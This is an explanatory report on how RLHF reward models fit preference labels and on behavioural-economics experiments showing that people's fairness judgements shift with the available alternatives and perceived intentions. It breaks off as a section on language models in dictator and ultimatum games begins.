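# How the options shown and the intentions perceived affect human preference labels

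## How a preference label becomes a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt and record which is better. Developers use these records to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model until it tends to produce high-scoring responses. The method suits tasks that have no answer key. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can say which is better without being able to write a better one.

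The usual way of turning preference labels into reward scores treats each judgement as a slightly noisy measurement of a response's fixed score. But in experiments on fairness and choice, people often judge the same outcome differently when the alternatives change or when they perceive a different intention behind it. How these shifts affect a trained model depends on the details of its training, so this section describes those first.

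### Collecting the labels

A labeller is a person or language model that judges responses to produce training data. A preference label is the labeller's recorded judgement that one response is better than another. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes current preference data as noisy and often produced by language models acting as judges.

The best-known public account of preference labelling by humans is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, gave them written instructions and asked them to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking is split into pairs, so four responses yield six labels and nine yield 36. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon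 and colleagues, 2019), had labellers pick the best of four responses, since someone who has already read the prompt can look at a few more responses with little extra effort. That team had also tried asking for absolute marks, but stopped because people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained numbers.

Lambert shows other formats in use: a side-by-side comparison with a button for ties, an eight-point scale that forces the labeller to lean one way, a thumbs up or down, and a grid of images from which the user picks one. He reports that, whatever the format, almost everyone trains on pairs that record only a chosen and a rejected response. Training usually leaves out how strongly the labeller preferred the chosen response and what else was on the screen.

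### Fitting scores to the labels

Developers make a reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model takes a prompt and one response as input.

Labellers disagree, so the fitted scores have to predict probabilities, not verdicts. (The contractors of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.) The standard link between scores and probabilities is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the score of response A, and $P(A \succ B)$ for the probability that a labeller prefers A to B. Then

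$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r(A) - r(B).$$

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's score minus B's. If 70 per cent of labels favour A, the score gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90 per cent preference gives about 2.2.

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. The training program minimises the sum of $-\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all pairs, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, identifies as logistic regression on score differences. Suppose the same pair has 100 labels, 70 for A and 30 for B, and the two scores start equal. Each label for A pushes the gap (A's score minus B's) up and each label for B pushes it down, and the size of each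 push equals the probability that the current scores give to the opposite label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this weighting as concentrating the training on pairs that the scores do not yet separate. At the start every push has size 0.5, so A's 70 labels outweigh B's 30 and the gap grows. It stops growing when 70 × (1 − p) equals 30 × p, where p is the predicted probability of A, which happens at p = 0.7, a gap of 0.85.

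The scores also yield predictions for comparisons that nobody made. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time, and B to C 70 per cent of the time. The two score gaps add up to about 1.69, which the formula converts to an 84 per cent preference for A over C. Much of the method's efficiency comes from inferring preferences this way instead of collecting more labels, but the inference is valid only if the labels behave like differences between fixed numbers.

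A reward score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding ten to every score changes no predictions. The amount added can also differ between prompts, and for that reason *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) states that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. Ouyang and colleagues set zero by convention at the average score of responses their labellers had written. All the information in a reward score comes from comparisons, so it matters a great deal what people were comparing.

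### Training the language model towards high scores

Once the reward model is ready, the labellers' part is over for that round. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million such trials per model. Pushed too far, a language model drifts towards text unlike anything the labellers judged, where the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

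$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\rho$ the original model, $\pi$ the model in training and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats preference training as a kind of voting, gives the ideal end point of this process. In the notation above, ideal training multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A score gap of 0.85 therefore raises the odds of A against B by a factor of about 2.3 when β is 1, and by a factor of about 4,800 when β is 0.1. Real training stops short of this ideal, but with a weak penalty, a modest distortion in the labels can still cause a large change in what the language model writes. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless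 Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a penalty weight of 0.001 and suggests that even this might be unnecessary.

### More than two options

Bradley-Terry covers pairs. For a larger option set, meaning all the options that a labeller sees together when making one judgement, the usual extension is the logit model. It gives option A, out of a set S, the probability

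$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r(j)}}.$$

With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Ziegler and colleagues used the four-option version to fit their best-of-four labels.

Let A have a score of 0.85 and B a score of zero, so that A wins 70 to 30. Now add C, also with a score of zero. The formula gives A 54 per cent and B and C 23 per cent each. A and B have both lost ground, but the ratio between them is still seven to three. It has to be, because the sum in the denominator is the same for both options and cancels out when one probability is divided by the other. This property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the form that Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, use, it requires that for any two option sets S and T that both contain A and B,

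$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(B \mid T)}.$$

Option-set dependence, which economists call menu dependence, means that the relative judgement of A and B changes with the other options. Xu and colleagues argue that judgements of text depend on the option set in this way. This report covers the evidence later.

A team that trains only on pairs doesn't need to assume IIA if its labellers also saw only pairs. But a contractor who ranks nine responses sees all nine at once, while training treats the ranking as 36 separate comparisons between two responses. If the presence of C affected how the contractor ranked A relative to B, the label for that pair reflects the effect, but the record doesn't show it.

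### One score, whatever the comparison and whoever the author

Fitting a reward model this way assumes that a response to a given prompt has one score, which does not depend on what labellers compared the response with, or on who they thought had produced it and why. The architecture enforces this because its only inputs are the prompt and the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known limitations of Bradley-Terry: "Same reward regardless of what alternatives were available."

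Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the labels but does not reach the reward model. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about a grant for low-income students. The answer depends on the user's income, which the reward model does not receive. By this definition, hidden context also includes the other responses on the screen and the labeller's idea of who or what wrote the text.

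The fitted score then reflects a mix of situations. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time when a certain third response is on the screen, and 50 per cent of the time when it is not. If the two situations are equally common in the data, 70 per cent of labels favour A and the score gap is again 0.85. That gap is wrong for both situations, and a reader cannot tell from it that the data combined two.

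*From Approximation to Emergence* offers a fair defence of the assumption. It presents Bradley-Terry as a local approximation that gives a simple training objective, and does not claim that human values are literally single numbers. IIA also reduces the number of parameters needed to describe choices among M options from M! (M × (M − 1) × … × 1) to M, according to Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on preference learning. For nine responses, that means nine scores instead of 362,880 numbers. But the reinforcement learning stage uses the scores beyond this local setting, applying them to new responses without any comparison and optimising hard against them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the mismatch to the origins of reinforcement learning, whose algorithms assume a stable reward for a given situation and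 action, while human preferences change over time.

A labeller whose choices depart from a fixed score has not necessarily made an error, because it may sometimes be reasonable for a preference to depend on which options are shown. The reward model, however, cannot distinguish reasonable departures from errors.

### Three things that "the alternatives" can mean

Talk of judgements that depend on "the alternatives" runs together three different things.

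The option set is the set of options the person choosing has in view. Someone torn between two flats may lean towards one of them after the letting agent shows them a third, even though neither of the original flats has changed.

The actor's alternatives are what the person or system under judgement could have done instead. Suppose a friend brings a limp petrol-station bouquet to dinner. It is a kind gesture if every other shop was shut, but it looks careless if the friend walked past an open florist on the way. The guest of honour receives the same flowers either way and is not choosing between bouquets. The friend's alternatives matter here because they are evidence of what the friend meant. In preference labelling, the actor's alternatives can overlap with the option set. When both responses on the screen come from one language model, a labeller may take the better one as proof of what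 the model could have written.

The comparison pool is the full collection of responses from which a dataset's comparisons are drawn. No labeller has to see the whole pool, but its makeup can affect a response's reward score, much as a chess player's ranking depends on who else is in her club. If she does well against attacking opponents and badly against cautious ones, she will finish near the top of a club full of attackers but lower in a club full of cautious players, even if she plays the same way in both.

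A response's reward score can depend on which other responses it is compared with. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and there are enough labels, the fit recovers the right score gap for every pair that labellers compare. When no set of scores can match all the preferences, the fit is a compromise, and Pukdee and colleagues show that pairs compared more often have more influence on it. Halpern and colleagues describe an idealised case, with unlimited labels and where each response can be given any score, in which the scores rank responses by their average win rate against the pool.

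Suppose every pair is equally common, and labellers prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 50 per cent of the time, and B to C 80 per cent of the time. A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 60 per cent, so B gets the higher score, although labellers who see the two side by side prefer A. If C is removed from the pool, A gets the higher score, even though the judgements of A against B are the same.

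Changing the options shown, or what the labeler thinks the actor could have done instead, changes the label. Changing the comparison pool can change the score even if every label stays the same. Each case below varies one of these three factors, or varies the perceived intention while keeping the outcome the same.

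## The same unfair offer with different alternatives: the mini-ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is a standard laboratory test of how people respond to unfair treatment. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) reports that responders almost never reject offers near half of the money but often reject offers below a fifth.

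These rejections show that people will pay to turn down an unfair offer, but not whether it seems unfair because of the split itself or because the proposer chose it when a better one was possible. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the ordinary game, where the proposer can offer any split. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) separated them by limiting proposers to two possible offers, one fixed and one that the experimenters varied.

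### Four games that share one offer

The fixed offer leaves the proposer with 8 units of money out of 10 and gives the responder 2, or 8/2 for short. There are four games, each with a different alternative:

- 5/5, an equal split
- 2/8, which leaves the proposer with the small share
- 8/2 again, so that the proposer has no real choice
- 10/0, which leaves the responder with nothing

Every player took part in all four games. Before learning the proposer's offer, the responder said whether they would accept each possible offer. This procedure, called the strategy method, records every responder's answer to 8/2 in every game, even when the proposer chose the alternative. The players were anonymous and met only once, so rejecting an offer could not win a responder better treatment later.

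Falk and Fischbacher report that responders rejected 8/2 in 44 per cent of cases when the alternative was 5/5 and in 27 per cent when it was 2/8. *Fairness overrides reputation* (2013), a later replication with Australian students, gives a rate of 9 per cent when the alternative was 10/0. About 31 per cent of proposers chose 8/2 over 5/5, and 73 per cent chose it over 2/8.

In every game, the responder can accept 2 units and let the proposer have 8, or reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The games differ only in what else the proposer could have offered.

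### Why a dislike of inequality cannot explain the rates

Outcome-based fairness judges an act only by who ends up with what. A well-known formal version comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*. People in this model value their own money but dislike inequality:

$$U = x - a\,\max(y-x,\,0) - b\,\max(x-y,\,0).$$

Here $x$ is the person's own payoff and $y$ the other player's, while $a$ measures the dislike of being behind and $b$ the dislike of being ahead. Accepting 8/2 puts the responder 6 units behind, so it is worth 2 − 6a. Rejecting gives both players zero, so it is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects whenever $a$ exceeds 1/3. For example, a responder with a = 0.2 values acceptance at 0.8 and accepts, while one with a = 0.5 values it at −1 and rejects.

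This calculation does not include the offer that the proposer passed over. The model predicts that the rejection rate equals the share of people whose $a$ is above 1/3, and that share cannot be 44 per cent in one game and 9 per cent in another when the same people play both. Random error in the choices would not explain the difference, since the error would be equally large in every game. A more elaborate formula would also fail if its only inputs were the two payoffs. Falk and colleagues apply their conclusion to this whole class of theories, and to the habit in economics of valuing an action by its consequences alone.

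A reward model given only the outcome has the same limitation. Suppose a developer treats each verdict as a preference label between 8/2 and nothing for anyone. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap in favour of 8/2 is about 0.24 in the 5/5 game, 0.99 in the 2/8 game and 2.3 in the 10/0 game. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from these three games and leaves out the alternatives, the fitted gap is about 1.0. This is coincidentally close to the gap in the 2/8 game, but much too large for the 5/5 game and much too small for the 10/0 game.

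### How the Falk-Fischbacher theory brings in the alternatives

Under intention-based fairness, people also judge an act by what the actor seems to have meant. To find out how people infer this, Falk and Fischbacher gave a questionnaire to 111 students in Zurich. The students imagined that another person was dividing 10 Swiss francs between herself and them, and rated the kindness of each division from −100 to +100. The questionnaire varied the divisions she could choose from. The average ratings of 8/2 (8 francs for her and 2 for the student) were as follows.

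| What the other person could offer | Kindness of 8/2 |
|---|---|
| Any split in whole francs | −71.9 |
| 8/2, 5/5 or 2/8 | −70.6 |
| 8/2 or 2/8 | −47.7 |
| Only 8/2 | −31.5 |
| 8/2 or something worse for the student | −9.1 |

An 8/2 split looks very unkind when the proposer could have offered an equal split. It looks less unkind when her only other option was to keep 2 francs and give away 8, because few people would blame her for declining that.

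Ratings of generous offers also depend on the alternatives. The students rated the kindness of 2/8 at 62.0 when the other person could choose freely, 41.1 when she had no choice, and 40.8 when it was the least generous offer she could make. When her options were 8/2 and 2/8, they rated 2/8 at 61.9, almost the same as when she could choose freely, but they rated 8/2 as about a third less unkind. They gave her full credit for the sacrifice of offering 2/8 without thinking she was obliged to make it.

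The theory turns these patterns into a product:

$$\text{kindness} = \text{intention factor} \times (x - y).$$

For a responder facing 8/2, the payoff difference is −6. The intention factor is 1 if the proposer could have given the responder more without ending up with less than the responder, and $e$ if she could not have given more, where $e$ is between 0 and 1 and varies from person to person. Someone with $e = 0$ minds only what the other person did on purpose, and someone with $e = 1$ minds only the outcome, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

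If every offer better for the responder would have put the proposer behind, the factor is 1 minus the ratio of the disadvantage she avoided to the advantage she took, with a minimum of $e$. If the alternative to 8/2 is 3/7, she avoided being 4 behind and took a lead of 6, so the factor is 1/3 or $e$, whichever is larger. If the alternative is 2/8, both amounts are 6, so the factor is $e$.

Responders value their own money plus a term for paying the proposer back. This term multiplies the perceived kindness by the change that the responder makes to the proposer's payoff, and by a number $k$ for how much the responder cares about reciprocity. Rejecting an unkind offer multiplies two negative numbers, so it brings satisfaction, which the responder weighs against the 2 units lost. The solution is a probability of acceptance, because the unkindness of the offer depends partly on how likely the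 proposer thought it was to succeed. With the total stake counted as 1, the probability of accepting 8/2 is

$$\frac{5}{12k} \ \text{ against 5/5}, \qquad \frac{5}{12ek} \ \text{ against 2/8},$$

with a ceiling of 1. (The published article attaches these formulas to the wrong games, as its own discussion makes clear.) Since $e$ is at most 1, acceptance is at least as likely against 2/8, which is what happened. If all responders were alike, rejection rates of 44 and 27 per cent would imply that $k$ is about 0.74 and $e$ about 0.77.

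The theory fits the 10/0 game poorly. When the proposer could not have offered more, the intention factor is $e$, so the predicted rejection rate is again 27 per cent, but the observed rate was 9 per cent. Under the theory, proposers are blamed for passing over a better offer but get no credit for passing over a worse one. The Zurich students, however, did seem to give such credit. They rated 8/2 at −31.5 when it was the only option and at −9.1 when the alternatives were worse. But the evidence for this credit is uneven. *Fairness overrides reputation* reports that an experiment by Sutter (2007) found a rejection rate of almost 28 per cent in the same 10/0 game.

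### Is it the intention, or just the better offer?

A responder who rejects 8/2 because 5/5 was possible may be punishing the proposer for a mean choice, or may just be comparing 2 with the 5 they could have had. Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012), in *There's Something about a Fair Split*, point out that this comparison requires no thought about intentions, and that varying the alternatives cannot separate the two explanations. They quote another critic, Sandbu, as saying that the effect "reveals nothing about intentions."

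One way to separate the effects of intentions and outcomes is to keep both offers but take the choice away from the proposer. The replication in *Fairness overrides reputation* compared two groups of psychology students. In the first group, 50 responders believed that proposers were choosing the offers, and 60 per cent rejected 8/2 when the alternative was 5/5. In the second group, 45 responders learned that a coin flip would decide, and 37 per cent rejected the same offer. Rejection rates in the second group still varied somewhat with the alternative, but only the difference between the 5/5 and 10/0 games was statistically significant. The study concludes that intentions and outcomes both matter, and that intentions matter more.

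Radke and colleagues had 50 people play 128 rounds each as responders. In some rounds they believed that a human proposer had chosen the offer, and in others that a computer had picked it at random on the proposer's behalf. The proposer's earnings depended on the responder's answer in both cases. Averaged over both kinds of round, people rejected 8/2 in 47 per cent of rounds when the alternative was 5/5, 39 per cent when it was 2/8, 22 per cent when it was 8/2 again, and 19 per cent when it was 10/0. The rates for 8/2 and 10/0 did not differ reliably, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that responders reward a proposer for avoiding a worse offer.

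Whether a human or the computer made the choice affected the rejection rate only when the alternative was 5/5. In that case, participants rejected 52 per cent of the offers chosen by humans and 42.5 per cent of those chosen by the computer. The 5/5 alternative therefore raised the rate by roughly 20 points over the game with no alternative when the computer chose, and a human choice added about ten more. By these figures, the comparison of payoffs accounts for most of the increase, contrary to the conclusion of the Australian study. Differences in design could explain the disagreement. Each Australian student judged only a handful of offers, and different people made up the two groups, while the Dutch participants switched between human and computer rounds more than a hundred times.

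A labeller comparing two responses side by side may mark the mediocre one down because its author could evidently have done better, or because the better response raises the standard. In the first case, the effect should weaken once the labeller learns that two different systems wrote the responses. In the second, it should make no difference who wrote which. The bargaining results suggest that both effects would occur, but none of these experiments involved text.

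### One alternative or all of them

Real proposers, like real chatbots, usually have more than one alternative. The Falk-Fischbacher theory compares the offer with each alternative separately, so a single reasonable and more generous alternative makes 8/2 fully intentional, whatever else was available. Under a rival theory by Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), an offer is unkind to the extent that it gives the responder less than the midpoint between the best and worst amounts they could have got.

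In *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, Hinz and Nicklisch (2015) tested both ideas with twelve small ultimatum games, each of which allowed an 8/2 offer. They recruited 496 students at the University of Hamburg for an online experiment, 427 of them as responders. Each responder judged every possible offer in all twelve games, which appeared in random order. The experimenters later paid one in ten pairs for one randomly drawn game.

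| Other offers open to the proposer | Rejection rate of 8/2 | Intention factor | Distance of 2 from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/2 again | 35% | e | 0 |
| 9/1 | 32% | e | +0.5 |
| 5/5 | 57% | 1 | −1.5 |
| 7/3 | 55% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4/3 | 54% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3/4 | 49% | 5/6 or e | −1.0 |
| 3/7 | 48% | 1/3 or e | −2.5 |
| 10/0, 9/1, 5/5 | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 10/0, 9/1, 6/4 | 48% | 1 | 0 |
| 9/1, 7/3, 6/4 | 59% | 1 | −0.5 |
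| 9/1, 7/3, 5/5 | 61% | 1 | −1.0 |
| 7/3, 6/4, 5/5 | 62% | 1 | −1.5 |

In the games with two options, the rejection rate rises from about a third to more than half when the proposer could have offered more without ending up with less than the responder. Responders rejected the offer almost as often when the proposer withheld one extra unit (the 7/3 and 4/3 games) as when the proposer withheld three (the 5/5 game). This pattern fits the intention factor, which is 1 in all three games, better than it fits measures that grow with the size of the shortfall, such as regret, the gap between what an actor did and the best it could have done.

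The midpoint theory does worse in these games. It predicts the most rejections when the alternative is 3/7, but that alternative led to fewer rejections than 7/3 did. It also predicts no rejections when the alternative is 9/1, because the offer of 2 is then above the midpoint, but a third of responders rejected it. Hinz and Nicklisch tested a simplified version of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, so these results may not count against the full version.

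With four options, the pairwise theory fails too. It predicts the same rejection rate in all five games, because in each one the proposer could have offered more without ending up with less than the responder. The observed rates fall into two groups, around 50 and 60 per cent, and every difference between the groups is statistically significant. The extra options change the rejection rate even when the offer and the fair alternative stay the same. Adding 10/0 and 9/1 to the choice between 8/2 and 5/5 lowers the rejection rate from 57 to 50 per cent, while adding 7/3 and 6/4 instead raises it to 62 per cent.

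The rejection rate seems to depend on where 8/2 ranks in the set. In the two games with lower rates, it was the second-best offer the responder could have received, and in the other three it was third or last. Hinz and Nicklisch propose a hybrid theory that keeps the intention factor but compares each offer with the median of the set. The theory separates the two groups of games correctly, though they devised it after seeing the results. Its formula also predicts that the rejection rate in the lower group will match the 35 per cent of the game with no choice, but the actual rate is well above that.

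Most responders accept 8/2 when the proposer has no choice, but most reject it when the proposer could have offered 5/5. This reversal is the most awkward result in the table for anyone recording these decisions as training data. A model given only the split must assign 8/2 a single score relative to both players getting nothing, and that score can match the majority in only one of the two games.

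The effect would show up most directly when people judge one response at a time, as with a thumbs up or down. In a side-by-side comparison, the label stays the same if an added alternative makes both responses look worse by the same amount. It flips only when the alternative makes one response look worse by more than the other, and an experiment with a single fixed offer cannot detect that difference.

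### Rejections when the proposer has no choice

About 35 per cent of the Hamburg responders and 22 per cent of those in the Dutch experiment rejected 8/2 even when the proposer could offer nothing else. They gave up money to avoid an unequal result, and cannot have been punishing a mean choice because the proposer had no choice. Outcome-based fairness is incomplete, but a theory based only on intentions would also fail, so Falk and Fischbacher's formula gives many people an $e$ above zero. The Zurich students likewise rated 8/2 as unkind even when it was forced.

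Other results suggest that what the proposer could have done matters less in some settings, or that rejection can mean something else. Falk and Fischbacher cite Bolton and colleagues (1998) and Cox (2003) as disagreeing about the role of intentions. Hinz and Nicklisch cite an experiment by Pelligra (2011) with the trust game, in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back. Pelligra varied the first player's alternatives, and the second player's trustworthiness did not change.

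Responders may also reject an offer to influence the proposer's later offers. Another experiment in *Fairness overrides reputation* had pairs play two rounds together before changing partners, and announced the decisions to the whole group. Rejection rates did not differ significantly from the one-off version when the proposer had a real choice. But when both offers were 8/2, almost half of the 96 responders refused, far more than in the one-off version. They refused most often in the first round with a new partner, and many explained afterwards that they wanted to warn the proposer against making such an offer again. Labellers who know that their answers will shape a model's later behaviour might similarly mark a response down to discourage more like it.

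*Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012) questions whether rejection expresses a commitment to fairness at all. In its experiments, people who rejected unfair offers were no more likely than others to behave generously or cooperatively in other games. The study interprets a refusal as a way of not accepting an inferior position. If that is right, rejections partly reflect a motive specific to the person receiving the offer, which a bystander might not share.

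### Judges with nothing at stake

Labellers usually have no personal stake in the answers they compare, as when a contractor judges two answers to a stranger's question. The Zurich questionnaire is closer to this situation than the bargaining games are, because the students had no money at stake. Their ratings still depended heavily on the alternatives, so the effect does not require real money. But the students imagined themselves as the recipient, which many labellers have no reason to do.

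In the dictator game, one player divides money with another who has no say. Falk and Fischbacher summarise the usual result as about 80 per cent of dictators giving something, up to half, and the rest giving nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) also let dictators take money from the other player, and giving fell. That is odd if giving reflects a steady taste for sharing, because someone who prefers giving a dollar to giving nothing should like taking a dollar even less. One explanation is that the new options changed the meaning of the old ones, so that giving nothing, previously the most selfish choice available, became a moderate one.

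List's observations of what dictators do leave open whether onlookers also see the acts differently. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) asked people who were not playing to rate how socially appropriate each possible action was, and paid them if their rating matched the most common one. Ratings of the same final division differed between a game in which the dictator could only give and one in which the dictator could also take. Because of the payment rule, these ratings measure what people expect others to consider appropriate, which may differ from their private opinions. This is less of a drawback for labelling, because labellers who work from written instructions are also trying to apply a shared standard.

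Krupka and Weber's raters had no stake in the division, no proposer to punish and no status to defend, yet the options available to the actor still affected their judgement. So wounded pride and the wish to warn proposers, which may drive some rejections in the ultimatum game, cannot fully explain the effect of the options. A labeller with no interest in the outcome could also produce labels that depend on what else the actor could have done, provided that the labelling screen gives some indication of the alternatives.

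## The same outcome from a person, a random device or an AI system

The coin-flip and computer experiments gave conflicting results on how much a proposer's perceived intention matters. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, ran a cleaner test with 112 students in Zurich. They kept the possible moves the same and changed only who or what chose among them.

### The moonlighting game

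The students played in pairs. Each player started with 12 points, each worth one Swiss franc. Player A moved first and could give B up to 6 points, take up to 6, or do nothing. The experimenters tripled any gift, so giving 6 points added 18 to B's total. B could then reward A by giving up to 18 points, or punish A by spending up to 6 points, each of which removed 3 from A.

Suppose A takes 6 points, which leaves A with 18 and B with 6. If B spends 3 points on punishment, A finishes with 9 and B with 3. If A instead gives 6 points, A has 6 and B has 30, and if B then rewards A with 9 points, A finishes with 15 and B with 21. Someone in B's position who cared only about money would neither reward nor punish, because either would reduce their own points and the game ends there.

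In 33 of the pairs, A chose the move. In the other 23, an experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of B to determine what A gave or took, and A still gained or lost the points. Both versions used the strategy method, so B chose a response to each of the 13 possible moves in advance.

If the dice took points from B more often than a human player would, B might find the rule itself unfair and resent it. The team therefore matched the dice to the choices people had made in an earlier experiment with the same game, which meant a 24 per cent chance of a gift of 6 and a 7 per cent chance of a loss of 6. B players facing a human saw the same frequencies, described as earlier players' choices, so both groups had the same reason to expect each move.

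The table shows how B's answer changed A's points for five of the moves.

| A's move | A chose: average | A chose: median | Dice chose: average | Dice chose: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −8.1 | −9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Takes 3 | −4.7 | −6 | −2.3 | 0 |
| Nothing | −0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Gives 3 | 2.6 | 4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Gives 6 | 6.6 | 9 | 1.4 | 0 |

When A chose, B's response became about 1.2 points more favorable to A for every extra point A gave or refrained from taking. The effect fell to about 0.3 points, roughly a quarter as large, when dice chose instead and the outcome no longer reflected A's intention. This smaller effect was only weakly significant in the regression.

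The individual answers show a similar drop. When A chose the move, 76 per cent of B players rewarded gifts or punished taking, compared with 39 per cent when a dice roll determined it. No B player ignored every move when A chose, but 30 per cent did when the dice were used. Outcome-based fairness predicts no difference between the two versions, and a theory based purely on intentions predicts no response to the dice. The results fit neither theory, although on these figures intention accounts for most of the effect.

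### Why the dice isolate intention

Changing a proposer's alternatives also changes what the responder could have had, but the moonlighting game holds that constant. In both versions, a player who loses 6 points could have gained 18 instead, and the odds of each outcome are the same across versions. The two versions differ only in whether player A controls the move.

The design also removes the motive to reward someone just to increase the total payoff, because a reward only moves points from one player to the other. In some earlier experiments that found little effect of intention, rewarding the first player increased the total, so people who preferred a larger total would have rewarded anyone. Falk and colleagues add that first players in several of those experiments could be more or less kind but could not do harm, which may have made their intentions hard to notice.

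The test still has weaknesses. Only 23 people responded to the dice. A referee also pointed out that people may get angry at bad luck only once it happens. If so, answers given in advance would understate their reaction to the dice and make intention look more important than it is. The Dutch ultimatum experiment found a much smaller gap between responses to human choices and responses to random ones, so the weight people give to intention evidently varies a good deal with the setting.

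A reward model given only the outcome would have the same difficulty here as with the 8/2 offer, because the typical player punished a 6-point loss heavily in one version and did not punish it in the other.

### Whether a machine is more like a person or more like dice

People have plans and dice don't, but it is less obvious where machines fall between them. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game* reports that responders reject unfair offers significantly less often when they believe they are playing against a computer, which puts computers closer to dice.

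The best-known general claim is that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes," which is how Hidalgo sums up the findings he and his colleagues present in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). More than 6,000 Americans read short scenarios, half with only human actors and half with only machines doing the same things (Hidalgo, *trusting machines versus humans*). Readers judged a self-driving car that caused an accident as more harmful and less moral than a human driver who did the same thing. But Hidalgo's article for the World Economic Forum (2021) reports that people rated bias in hiring and university admissions as slightly worse when it came from a human.

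According to Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, people judge other people by harm multiplied by intention, but judge machines almost entirely by harm. This explains both results. People forgive a human driver somewhat more than a self-driving car because nobody means to have an accident, and they judge discrimination by a person more harshly because it can look deliberate.

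Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested the rule again with 625 people in Britain. Participants read nine scenarios about "Alice", who was either a person or one of four kinds of machine, and rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional her actions were. The team then fitted a formula that predicts wrongness $W$ from harm $H$ and intention $I$, all on scales from 0 to 1:

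$$\text{human: } W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI$$

$$\text{machine: } W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI$$

People judge machines more by harm and humans more by intention. The descriptions of the four machines varied in whether the machine could plan and act, which the researchers call agency, and whether it could feel. Only the descriptions of agency had a reliable effect. Putting extreme values into the fitted formulas gives the following predictions.

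| Predicted wrongness | Human | All machines | High-agency machine | Low-agency machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, no intention | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| No harm, full intention | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Severe harm, full intention | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

People judged accidents caused by a high-agency machine almost as leniently as accidents caused by a human. The experiment didn't include a chatbot, but one that talks through a plan probably seems more like the high-agency Alice than a spreadsheet does.

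The result supports the 2021 finding, but saying that people judge machines "by their outcomes" overstates the contrast with humans. Intention still counts against a machine, at more than half the weight it has for a human. Most effects were also smaller than in the book. Hidalgo worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check. Participants supplied the harm and intention ratings, so the weights show how the ratings correlate and do not prove that perceived intention caused the judgement.

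*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* states that existing studies have reached no consistent conclusion about how people judge the behaviour of AI. The studies may disagree partly because "machine" can mean anything from a mine robot to a language model handling someone's money.

### Language models that divide money for someone else

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, returned to the dictator and ultimatum games to study this question. They collected ratings of social appropriateness using Krupka and Weber's method. The four possible answers are scored from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), in steps of two-thirds.

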